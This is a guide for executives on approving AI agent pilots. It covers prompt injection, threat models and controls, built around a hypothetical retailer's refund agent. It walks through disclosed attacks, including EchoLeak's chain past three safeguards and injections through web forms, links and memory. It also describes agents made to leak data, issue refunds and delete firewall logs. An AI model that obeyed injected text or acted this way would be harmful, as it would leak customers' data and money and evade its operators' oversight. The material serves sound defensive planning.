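# What executives should require before approving AI agent pilots: threat models, prompt injection tests and incident playbooks

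## AI agents, pilots and prompt injection

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools, with little step-by-step human direction. While a chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, an agent can also look up the order, write to the customer and send the refund. Nearly all current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Few organisations build their own LLM. A provider supplies the model or the finished agent, and the deployer (the company or public body that runs the agent) connects it to its own data and systems.

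That connection often begins with a pilot, a time-limited trial of the agent with real data, users or systems. The hardest thing for the senior person approving the pilot to judge is prompt injection, which is text that makes an AI model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. Older business software does not have this weakness in the same form.

### What an agent consists of, and why a trial is not a rehearsal

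AI agents have much the same parts in every design. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that six national cyber security agencies issued in May 2026, lists the LLM, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The agencies also include the agent's privileges, which determine what it may do in other systems.

A hypothetical retailer runs a support-desk pilot for 40 working days. Its agent reads 400 customer emails a day, looks up orders, replies, and issues refunds of up to $200. The model comes from a provider and can call functions, known as tools, to look up orders, send mail and issue refunds. The agent's data sources are the inbox and the order database. Its memory might hold notes on a customer from one exchange to the next, and its permissions determine whether a lookup can return only one customer's orders or everyone's.

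This agent reads 16,000 emails during the 40-day pilot, and anyone who knows the address can send one. The pilot is temporary, but its consequences are real. The agent refunds real money, and if it emails someone's home address to a stranger, ending the pilot won't undo the disclosure. A pilot is also when the deployer knows least about how the agent behaves, which is the reason for running one.

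Useful agents often need broad capabilities, including access to files, databases and credentials and the power to make transactions, according to Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a submission to the US government from the AI company Perplexity. The deployer therefore can't make an agent harmless by withholding all access. Organisations have long tolerated the risk of giving staff similar access because, the submission explains, most people act in good faith, audits and consequences deter many of the rest, and people work fairly slowly. An agent acts at machine speed and isn't deterred by the threat of losing a job.

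### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the agent's own input. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test AI travel agent that the security company's researchers built in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for making agents without programming. With a simple injection of this kind, they got the agent to leak credit card data and book a trip for $0.

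An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without any access to the agent. The attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or file, and they take effect when the agent reads that content. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the employer's screening system to approve the candidate. This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect injection that causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions.

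At the support desk, the two kinds are nearly the same. A customer's email is the request the agent is there to handle, but it is also content from a stranger. The retailer therefore cannot tell the agent to ignore requests in emails. An honest customer and a thief both write in asking for a refund, possibly in the same words.

### One input for instructions and data

An earlier version of this problem, SQL injection, appeared in the 1990s. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website lets visitors search by name, and its program pastes whatever they type into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, and may then be able to read or alter every record in the database.

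Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program fixes the command in advance, with a placeholder for the visitor's name, and passes the name separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor types as a value to look for, never as part of the command.

The deployer's instructions, the user's request and the email the agent has just opened all enter an LLM as one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text it processes. The model uses the whole sequence to compute which token is likely to come next. David C explains that the distinction between instruction and data does not exist at this level, so developers cannot enforce it. They can train a model to prioritise its operator's text, mark outside text as outside, or scan for suspicious phrases. Each of these can lower the odds that an injected instruction will work, but the first two still depend on the statistical process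 the attacker is trying to influence, and a scanner can only catch phrasing it recognises. None of them can guarantee that instructions and data stay separate, as a parameterised database query can.

Li and colleagues point out that text an agent's model generates at one step can serve as its prompt at the next. A sentence from an incoming email can therefore become part of the agent's own plan.

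David C thinks it quite possible that developers will never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, though this is a judgement about current models, not a proof. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) takes a similar view from inside a provider, describing indirect injection as a technical problem that can't be solved once and then left alone. Google would have a strong commercial reason to announce a cure if it had one. Deployers should be wary of any vendor who offers to stop prompt injection outright, and more interested in one who can explain how, and by how much, a product reduces it.

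### The confused deputy

If the flaw will not go away, it helps to ask what an attacker gains by exploiting it. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that someone with less authority manipulates into using its authority for them. The six agencies illustrate this with an imaginary procurement agent that has wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. Nobody notices for some time because the logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions.

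Developers can fix a confused deputy in conventional software, but David C argues that an LLM is "inherently confusable" and that designers should assume an injection could do as much damage as giving the attacker the agent's tools directly. For the retailer, this means assuming that anyone with an email account may be able to issue refunds. If an organisation cannot accept the risk that remains after it adds safeguards, the task may be unsuitable for an LLM.

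The programmer Simon Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Together, these allow an injected instruction to make an agent fetch confidential data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. The support desk has all three by design, in its order records, incoming mail and replies. It also faces the risk of fraudulent refunds, which the trifecta does not cover because a refund costs the retailer money even if no data leaks.

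### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of the three-part combination is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their own emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security privately reported to Microsoft that an outsider could extract confidential information from Copilot by sending a single email. Nobody at the receiving company had to click on anything. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

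Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. The attacker's email was worded like ordinary business correspondence to a human reader, which got it past Microsoft's filter for injections. When the employee later asked Copilot a normal work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and followed the email's instructions: it placed confidential details inside a web address and included that address in its answer. A second Microsoft safeguard was supposed to strip outside links from answers, but it missed this one because of its format. The employee's software then tried to load the address automatically, as it would a picture. A third safeguard restricted such loading to approved sites, but the attacker got around it by routing the request through an approved Microsoft service, which passed the data on.

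Three reasonable defences failed in a row. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. For about four months before the fix, customers had been running a product with a serious hole that only Microsoft and the researchers are known to have been aware of.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It affected a real product in wide use, but the only people known to have carried out the attack were the researchers who reported it.

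### Later disclosures, and the question of losses

Other researchers have since found the same pattern in one product after another. Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for agents that work with customer records, proved vulnerable twice through public web forms. In 2025 the security company Noma Security placed instructions in a form for sales enquiries and showed that an agent reading the entry could leak customer data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce responded by restricting agents to trusted web addresses. That fix did not stop data from leaving by email, as another company, Capsule Security, showed in April 2026 by again putting instructions into a public Agentforce form.

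Capsule found a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, where text in a form could make an agent send customer data to an attacker's email address. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports both flaws and the patches each company has issued.

Links can carry injections too. SearchLeak, a flaw that the data security company Varonis published in June 2026, affected the enterprise version of Microsoft 365 Copilot. When an employee clicked a crafted link, it set off a search that the attacker had written. Varonis considered the flaw critical. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5, citing the required click, while the National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, judging that no user interaction was required. Because scores can differ in this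 way, executives should ask who assigned the severity score when a briefing gives only one.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (August 2026) showed, among other things, that a malicious web page could write instructions into the memory of Microsoft's consumer assistant, Copilot Personal. The instructions remained even after the user changed passwords. Microsoft released patches about eight months after Varonis reported the problem.

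The ways an agent can leak data are often hard to spot in advance. In May 2026, Willison (2026) described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which had a seemingly harmless ability to email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain images that the user's mail program fetched from outside, and fetching them could leak data.

The most telling demonstration for a support desk dates from July 2025, when Zenity Labs, a security research group, built a replica of a customer-service agent that Microsoft had promoted as a showcase for Copilot Studio. A single email made the replica reply with customer data. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) called the result sobering, although its writer admits an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports. That suspicion is fair. Many of these researchers work for companies that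 sell protection against the attacks they publish, so the software vendors' patches are better evidence that the flaws existed.

Researchers staged these attacks, so they are not a record of actual losses. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had exploited CoSnitch. Secondary accounts sometimes obscure this distinction. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, classifies Capsule's findings as an incident with "realized harm", apparently because the researchers' own tests extracted data.

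However, the absence of known exploitation is only limited reassurance, because a victim might never learn of a leak. A 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature let attackers send stolen data out from the provider's servers, so the customer's own monitoring might have recorded nothing.

### Injections already in circulation

Two groups have searched for prompt injections in actual use. Google's threat intelligence staff searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, and published the results in a post in April 2026. Most of the injections they found were tame: pranks, notes steering AI summaries, attempts to win recommendations for a business, and text meant to drive AI crawlers away. A small number of pages tried to steal data or delete a user's files, mostly by crude means. This malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and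 February 2026, though the post does not include the underlying counts.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, with some additions from two other sources, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The rate in the main archive was roughly one page in 120,000. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the cases, and the most common one instructed the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. When the researchers tested such text on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models reading plain text.

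These figures probably understate the risk to a deployer. Both teams began by searching for familiar phrases, which the EchoLeak email succeeded by avoiding. Both also looked at public web pages, whereas the support-desk agent reads private mail.

Microsoft's security researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 legitimate businesses, designed to plant a recommendation in an AI assistant's memory. The prompt was typically behind a button offering to summarise a page. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud, a much larger company, said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that requested local data and operating instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company had used them as an anti-abuse measure.

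Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are also developing tools for these attacks. But on present evidence, the first injection a pilot agent encounters is more likely to come from a company's marketing department than from a criminal.

### What the six agencies advise

Governments have issued guidance on AI agents without waiting for a large loss. The May 2026 guidance (hereafter "the six-agency guidance") came from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies do not oppose agents, but they advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to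 use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process needs an agent, since simplifying or abolishing the process may carry less risk.

Read strictly, this advice would rule out many pilots that companies want to run. The support desk handles personal data and pays out money, and in one of the agencies' cautionary scenarios, an attacker reaches billing and refunds through an agent that triages support tickets. An executive can still approve such a pilot, but doing so departs from the plain wording of the advice, and the reasons should be in writing.

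CISA (2026), in its notice announcing the guidance, picks out threat modelling, limits on access, layered defences, continuous monitoring and regular security assessments. For a pilot, these translate into things that an executive can ask to see:

- a threat model, which is a written account of what an attacker could want, how the attacker could get it through this system, and what stands in the way
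- limits that hold the agent to least privilege, meaning only the access its task needs
- a prompt injection test by a third-party tester, who belongs to neither the deployer nor the provider
- an incident playbook, a written and rehearsed procedure for detecting, stopping, investigating and reporting a failure
- evidence that each of these exists in the running system as well as on paper
- the name of the person who accepts the residual risk, the part that remains once every control is in place

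## The documented threat model

Someone has to work out what could go wrong before testers can choose what to attack or staff can rehearse an incident. Software engineers have done this for decades by writing threat models. The six agencies advise operators to write one while planning an agent's deployment, because an agent can significantly change the threats to the systems it joins. For a small pilot, the document may be only a few pages long. Its core is a list of the ways that something an outsider can write, or an ordinary fault, could lead the agent to take a harmful action.

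The usual method needs one change for agents. Engineers normally assume that a program does what its code specifies, but with an agent they should assume that the model might use its tools in any way its permissions allow. This follows David C's advice to design as though an injection will succeed.

### The support desk in full

The hypothetical retailer sells household goods online and has 90,000 customers on file. For 40 working days, its agent will answer a support inbox that receives 400 emails a day, some with photographs or PDFs attached. The model runs on the provider's servers. The project team proposes to give the agent five tools:

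- order lookup, which searches all orders by number, name or email address and returns the customer's name, delivery address, purchases and payments
- email, which can send a reply to any address
- refund, which pays up to $200 to the card used for the order, with no limit on the number of refunds
- parcel tracking, which queries an outside courier-data company and returns whatever text that company supplies
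- notes, which saves remarks about a customer for the agent to read when the customer next writes

Staff decide on refunds above $200 using a summary the agent writes. Every Friday, the finance team compares the week's refunds with the goods customers have returned. Several parts of this first proposal are unsafe.

### From data flows to paths

The team starts by drawing the data flows, with a box for each system and an arrow for each movement of data. At the support desk, the model receives emails from the inbox, sends queries to the order database, the courier company and the notes, and sends commands to the refund system and the outgoing mail server. Every customer's email also goes to the model's provider, which is easy to forget when the model feels like part of the retailer's own software. Li and colleagues note that sensitive data can also move inside an agent system through tool outputs,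 working files and memory entries, so the drawing needs those routes too.

Next, the team marks every source that an outsider can write to. These include the email text and attachments. The order database is easy to overlook, but customers fill in its "delivery instructions" field at checkout, and the agent reads that field whenever it looks up an order. Noma Security's attack on Agentforce similarly went through a web form. The courier company writes the tracking text. The agent writes the notes, but it bases them on customers' emails, so an outsider can influence the notes too.

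The team then lists each tool with its permissions. In *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, recommends classifying tools by function, type of access, reversibility and how critical the risk is before granting any of them. The list should record everything the tool's credentials permit, which may be far more than the agent's instructions mention. For example, the project team might describe the order lookup as a way to find the customer's order, when its credentials give access to the records of all 90,000 customers. The six agencies give the similar example of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

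The threat model next names the attackers and what each one wants. Li and colleagues distinguish people who control outside content, suppliers of components, attackers on the network, insiders, and people with access to a user's device. For the retailer, the first group includes a customer who wants money back for goods he has kept, a stalker looking for a former partner's new address, and a criminal collecting customer records in bulk. Anyone who breaks into the courier company belongs to the second group. An insider might be an employee who knows which phrases the agent treats as proof of a return.

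A threat model that covers only prompt injection will miss attacks that don't involve the language model. Li and colleagues cite one such case in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, where a flaw let an attacker run code on a user's computer after one click.

With this material, the team can trace paths from untrusted text to harmful action. The support desk has five sources that outsiders can influence: emails, attachments, order fields, tracking text and notes. It could do harm in four main ways: paying a wrongful refund, disclosing personal data, sending a false or abusive message in the retailer's name, or ceasing to serve customers. That makes 20 combinations, but many overlap. For example, an injection in an attachment and one in the body of an email both lead to the same refund tool and meet the same control. It often helps to start with the harmful action and work backwards to what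 could trigger it.

### Impact, likelihood and reversibility

The six agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Impact is the easiest of these to estimate, because the team can calculate an upper limit on a financial loss:

loss = amount per action × actions per day × days until someone notices

Suppose a customer finds a message that reliably produces a refund and posts it on a forum, and 100 customers a day copy it. The retailer could lose $20,000 a day, or $100,000 over the five working days between the finance team's Friday checks. The $200 limit, which looked like the proposal's main safeguard, caps the size of each refund but not the number of refunds. A cap on each day's total refunds, or a check each evening, would reduce the loss far more than lowering the per-refund limit to $150.

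The threat model needs a separate rating for reversibility. Mallah argues that treating reversible and irreversible actions alike leads to systematic underestimates of the consequences of failure. The retailer can charge a customer again for goods that never came back, with some trouble and some bad debts, but it can't retrieve a home address from a stalker.

Likelihood is the least reliable of the three ratings because there is no good record of losses to calculate a rate from, and an attacker who fails can try again with different words. A team can still judge how many people could try an attack, how much effort an attempt takes and how much the attacker would gain. The likelihood of attempts through the support desk is high because anyone can email it and a refund is worth having. Attempts through the courier company are less likely because breaking into it takes much more work.

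Attacks also require less and less effort. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the start of December, describes intruders who use AI agents to automate stages of their attacks. CISA says the underlying techniques are unchanged, but attackers can reach more organisations and try a wider range of paths. The alert concerns network intrusions, so it is only indirect evidence about hostile emails to a support agent. Still, it is a reason not to rate a path as unlikely merely because the retailer is small or the attack is tedious. If the harm would be severe and permanent, a low likelihood is a poor reason to leave the path without a control.

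### The support-desk threat table

Each path then gets a control, an owner and a test. The table lists owners by job title, but a real document would list them by name.

| Path | Impact | Likelihood | Reversible? | Control | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's email persuades the agent to refund goods that never came back | High if many customers copy it | High | Partly | The refund system pays only after the warehouse logs the return, and up to a daily total | Head of payments | Send false claims in varied wording; the system pays none of them |
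| An email gets the agent to disclose another customer's address or orders | High | Medium | No | The lookup opens only orders linked to the sender's confirmed address, and replies go only to that address | Data protection officer | Plant a fictitious customer's record and request it from another account; nothing from it leaves |
| An attacker takes over the courier company's service and puts instructions in its tracking text | High | Low | No, if data leaks | The tracking tool passes on only a status code and a date | IT manager | Substitute an imitation service that returns instructions; none of the text reaches the model |
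| An email plants a false note ("refunds pre-approved") that the agent reads later | Medium | Medium | Partly | Notes have fixed fields with no free text | Support manager | Attempt to plant a note, then write again the next day; the agent's treatment of the customer is unchanged |
| With no attacker involved, a confirmation goes missing and the agent repeats a refund | Low each time | High | Mostly | The refund system rejects a second payment for the same item | Head of payments | Cut the connection just after a refund; the customer receives one payment |
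| A flood of emails, or a loop in the agent's own work, exhausts the budget and delays real customers | Medium | Medium | Mostly | Limits apply to each sender and each day, and staff take the overflow | Support manager | Send a day's emails in an hour; staff receive the overflow |

All six controls are in ordinary software outside the model, where an injected instruction can't switch them off. Adding a sentence to the agent's instructions, such as "never reveal another customer's details", is easy and may help, but it relies on the model, which the attacker is trying to mislead.

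The owner should have the authority to change or stop the system involved. For example, the head of payments can change the refund system, but the manager of the AI project probably can't. The test needs a result that anyone can recognise as a pass or a failure, so that a third-party tester can later build attack cases from the test.

The threat model should also record residual risks, which remain after controls are in place. For example, a customer who posts back an empty box may still get a refund if the warehouse logs the parcel without opening it. The retailer had this problem before it had an agent, but an agent can make it worse by handling claims faster and with less scrutiny than an experienced employee would.

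### What published lists add

A team may know its own systems well but know little about what attackers have done elsewhere, so published lists of attacks are useful for checking a first draft of the threat model. They are less useful as a starting point, because the team may be tempted to copy the headings and write a sentence under each one.

The shortest is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit community known for its lists of common weaknesses in web software. OWASP (2025) released it in December 2025 after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. A review board with members from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated it. Many contributors work for companies that sell agent security, which is a reason to be careful with their products but little reason to distrust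 a free checklist.

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) summarises the ten risks:

- goal hijack, in which malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do
- misuse of legitimate tools
- abuse of identities and privileges
- compromised components from suppliers
- unexpected execution of code
- poisoning of the agent's memory or context
- insecure messages between agents
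- failures that cascade from one agent to others
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents, which act harmfully while appearing legitimate

Most of these already have a counterpart in the support-desk table, but the ninth does not. Staff approve refunds above $200 based on the agent's summary. A hostile email could lead the agent to write a persuasive but false summary, and a busy employee would then authorise a larger payment than the agent could make alone. The team should add this as a seventh path, perhaps with a control that shows staff the original email and the warehouse record beside the summary. Three other risks don't apply. This agent can't run code, which rules out unexpected execution, and it doesn't work with other agents, which rules out insecure messages and cascading failures between them. The document should give those reasons, because a later upgrade might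 make them false.

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, goes into more detail in ATLAS, its catalogue of the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems. *Updates* (2025), the October release notes, lists new entries for poisoning an agent's memory and for sending out stolen data through the agent's own tools, which correspond to two of the retailer's paths. A separate entry covers the courier company. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* defines tool poisoning as compromising a harmless tool already in the agent's environment, for example by altering its description or redirecting its output, to gain lasting influence over what the agent does.

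The catalogue changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a phase of work that contributed to more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies. ATLAS now has monthly releases, so a threat model should state which version its writers consulted. It also has a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones, which can help with likelihood ratings.

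Companies can also use ATLAS to find where one control would do the most good. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, describes how MITRE's researchers mapped incidents involving OpenClaw to the catalogue, drew the flow of each attack and looked for chokepoints, the techniques the attackers relied on. The retailer can do this on a small scale. Four of the six paths in its table can end in a refund, so the refund system is a better place for a strict check than any of the places where text comes in.

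But a long list of matched techniques is weak evidence of protection. The MITRE centre whose research Sundar directs published a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, based on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional systems. The study showed that high coverage of the catalogued techniques can hide gaps in how well the defences work. An executive should therefore give little weight to a slide claiming that a product "covers 90% of ATLAS".

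NIST describes the attacker more exactly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) proposes a classification of attacks on AI systems, which NIST published as draft SP 2400-102 on 9 November. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents, arranges them partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and adds an index of agent attacks. The previous edition also paired each kind of attack with countermeasures and assessed their limitations, according to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December 2026, so its categories may still change.

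Under capability and knowledge, the support desk's threat model should record that a hostile customer doesn't know the agent's instructions but can learn from its reply to every email. If the first false claim fails because it lacks a return number, the agent may explain that it needs one, and the second claim will include a number. Someone who plants text on a web page and waits for an agent to read it learns much less. The retailer should therefore rate the risk to its refund path on the assumption that an attacker will have many attempts and improve between them.

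### Causes other than a hostile message

The six-agency guidance groups risks into five classes by origin. Privilege risks come from giving the agent too much access. Design and configuration risks come from choices made while setting it up, and the guidance's example closely resembles the retailer's pilot. An organisation connects an outside scheduling component to an agent that sorts support tickets, without thoroughly reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker then compromises the component. The agent still relies on permission checks made at startup, so it can use account functions that should require a new check each time. Because the systems are poorly separated, the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

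Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its task in an unintended way or follows an instruction it should have refused. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has permission to change files across the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the evidence an investigator would need.

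Structural risks come from the connections between components, as when agents keep handing an unclear task to one another until the system runs short of resources. Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish which component or decision caused a mistake, such as a wrong payment. An attack catalogue may omit accountability risks because they aren't attacks. The retailer can check for them by asking whether, if a customer complained in week six about a refund in week one, an employee could reconstruct why the agent acted as it did.

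For failures that arise between components, the agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for accidents in which every part may have worked as specified. The analyst first decides which losses matter, then draws a diagram of who or what can command each part of the system and what feedback comes back. For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could do harm:

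- nobody gives the command when the system needs it
- someone or something gives it when it is harmful
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or continues for too long

The last step is to work out how each of these could come about.

At the support desk, the agent sends commands to the refund system and receives confirmations of payment as feedback. Suppose the refund system pays a customer $120 but the confirmation is lost. With no sign that the payment went through, the agent sends the command again, as many programs would, and the customer receives $240. A review of either part alone might find nothing wrong, because the refund system correctly paid two requests, each below $200, and the agent reasonably repeated a request that seemed to have failed. Li and colleagues warn of this kind of fault, in which a recovery mechanism repeats an action or applies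 a result to a situation that has since changed.

The same analysis also identifies less dramatic problems. If the agent sends a refund before it cancels the replacement order, the customer gets both the money and the goods. If it never sends a refund that is due, the retailer may break consumer law. A catalogue of attacks would not include a missing payment.

STPA-Sec, a security extension, also considers attackers who cause the unsafe conditions on purpose. A full analysis is slow and needs someone who knows the method. The agencies recommend it but cite no trial comparing it with simpler methods on AI agents, so the case for it rests on its logic and its record in other fields. For one agent with five tools, the retailer could apply the four questions to the refund and email commands and leave the rest until the system grows.

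### Telling a usable document from a generic one

A generic threat model might contain the line "Prompt injection: high risk, mitigated by guardrails and monitoring." That line is too vague to dispute or test, and it would apply equally to a hospital or an airline. The corresponding line in the retailer's table identifies the email, the refund system, the warehouse record and the person responsible for making the check work.

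An executive without technical training can tell the two apart by choosing one row and asking its owner to explain it. The owner should be able to say which tool carries out the harmful action, whose credentials it uses, how much the company could lose before anyone noticed, and what result would show that the control had failed. An owner who has to ask the vendor for every answer doesn't yet own the risk. An auditor has to check the running system separately to confirm that the controls exist.

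The rows that a team rejected are also informative. If every path in the document ends at a satisfactory control, the team probably recorded only the paths for which it had controls. A more believable document includes some uncomfortable entries, such as a medium risk that the team could not reduce and wants the executive to accept.

Mallah argues that people with no commercial interest in the system's deployment should identify its risks. A small company may find that impractical for a 40-day pilot, and outsiders may not know that customers can write in the delivery-instructions field. The retailer could reasonably have its own staff draft the threat model, including someone who answers customer emails and someone who runs payments, and then have a person outside the project challenge it. The vendor can supply facts about the product but shouldn't write the threat model, since it would be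 assessing a product it is selling.

### Threats that nobody has listed

A threat model based on known threats may miss the attack that succeeds. The six agencies say that knowledge of threats to agents is still evolving, and that frameworks focused on language models may not fully capture attacks unique to agents. They name ATLAS and OWASP's older list for language-model applications. The organisations behind both have since done more on agents, but no catalogue can include an attack nobody has thought of yet. Mallah argues more broadly that established security frameworks assume a fixed and bounded attack surface, whereas the attack surface of an agent connected to the internet is in principle the whole internet.

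In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove. NIST presents its proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems, which requires more than completing a checklist once.

The objection is strong against a threat model that lists known attack phrases, but much weaker against one that traces what the agent can access and what harm could result. An attacker can word a hostile email in endless ways, but the retailer's agent has five tools, and only one of them pays refunds. If the refund system requires a logged return, it refuses any payment without one, however the email is worded, so the team doesn't have to predict the text.

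EchoLeak supports this reply but also shows its limit. Filtering for suspicious text did not stop it. A team tracing the data would have started with Copilot reading outsiders' emails and internal files together, then looked for any way its answers could cause data to leave. But the data left through an automatically loaded image address, which a team could easily have omitted from its diagram. The Copilot Cowork flaw that Willison described would have been just as easy to miss.

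Tracing therefore requires a deployer to find every route by which the agent can act or send data, instead of predicting every hostile message, which is impossible. Finding every route is difficult, but deployers can make real progress, most easily when the agent has few tools. They can be less confident when the provider controls much of the product or several agents work together. Li and colleagues note that the number of possible chains of action grows as a team adds tools, connectors and services.

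The diagram will also go out of date, so the retailer should revisit its threat model whenever it adds a tool or a data source, when the provider changes the model, and after any incident or near miss. A 40-day pilot may need only one or two such reviews. One is likely to come when the support manager, pleased with the results, asks whether the agent could also change delivery addresses.

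## Limits on what the pilot agent can do

If a hostile email gets past the model, the damage depends on what the agent can reach and what other software lets it do. David C therefore advises designers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that constrain its actions, instead of only trying to keep hostile text away from it. Keeping hostile text out still helps, but executives can't use it to determine the most the company could lose.

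### Controls that lower the odds

An input filter examines each email before the model reads it and flags suspicious text. Li and colleagues explain that even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 16 of the pilot's 16,000 emails contain an injection, and the retailer's filter flags 90% of those along with 1% of honest emails. It would flag about 14 attacks and 160 honest emails. Staff could easily check four or five flagged emails a day, but about two attacks would still reach the model, and an attacker can keep rewriting an email until it gets past the filter.

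According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, using plausible stories like those fraudsters tell people. For example, a filter would detect nothing suspicious in the text of a false claim to have returned a kettle on Tuesday.

Training a model to put its operator's text first has limits too. Li and colleagues report that newer models are generally better at this, but most evaluations have used conflicts that matter little for security, such as which language to answer in.

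### Rules outside the model

A refund limit written in the agent's instructions works only if the model follows it. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, point out that a new version of the model may interpret the limit differently. They built a demonstration agent that handles returns much as the retailer's does, and considered a customer who demands a $10,000 refund on a $149 order. Code that compares the amount with the limit would refuse that request both before and after a model update.

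When ordinary software enforces the limit, the model can only request an action, such as a $120 refund on a particular order. A separate program, often called a gateway, looks up the order. It checks that the warehouse has logged the return, compares the amount with the price paid and the $200 limit, and counts the day's refunds so far. If every check passes, the gateway tells the payment system to issue the refund, using credentials that the model never holds.

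Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, sells such a gateway. It intercepts each request an agent sends through it and checks the request against fixed rules, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes. One of AWS's example rules lets a user named "refund-agent" process refunds below $500. The gateway refuses anything that no rule permits. This protects the retailer only if the payment system rejects refunds the agent sends by any other route.

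Fixed rules can still be wrong. One check in Saboo and Dong's sample code looks for the text "149.00" in a command to update an order, so a command that paid a larger sum and mentioned 149.00 elsewhere could pass. The retailer's gateway should compare the amounts as numbers. It should also use data that the model can't alter. If the model fills in the customer's email address, an injected instruction can make it fill in someone else's, so the mail server should check that the sender's address isn't forged and pass it directly to the gateway.

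### Identity, tools and isolation

The six agencies recommend that each agent have its own identity with its own cryptographic keys. If the support agent logs in as the support manager, it gains all of her access. Its actions are also hard to tell from hers in the logs, and IT staff can't lock it out without locking her out too.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises that a model should have no more privileges than the party interacting with it, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. At the support desk, that party is a customer, who may see her own orders and claim a refund but may not issue one. Under a strict reading of this advice, the agent's refund tool would only submit claims, and the gateway would decide whether to pay them.

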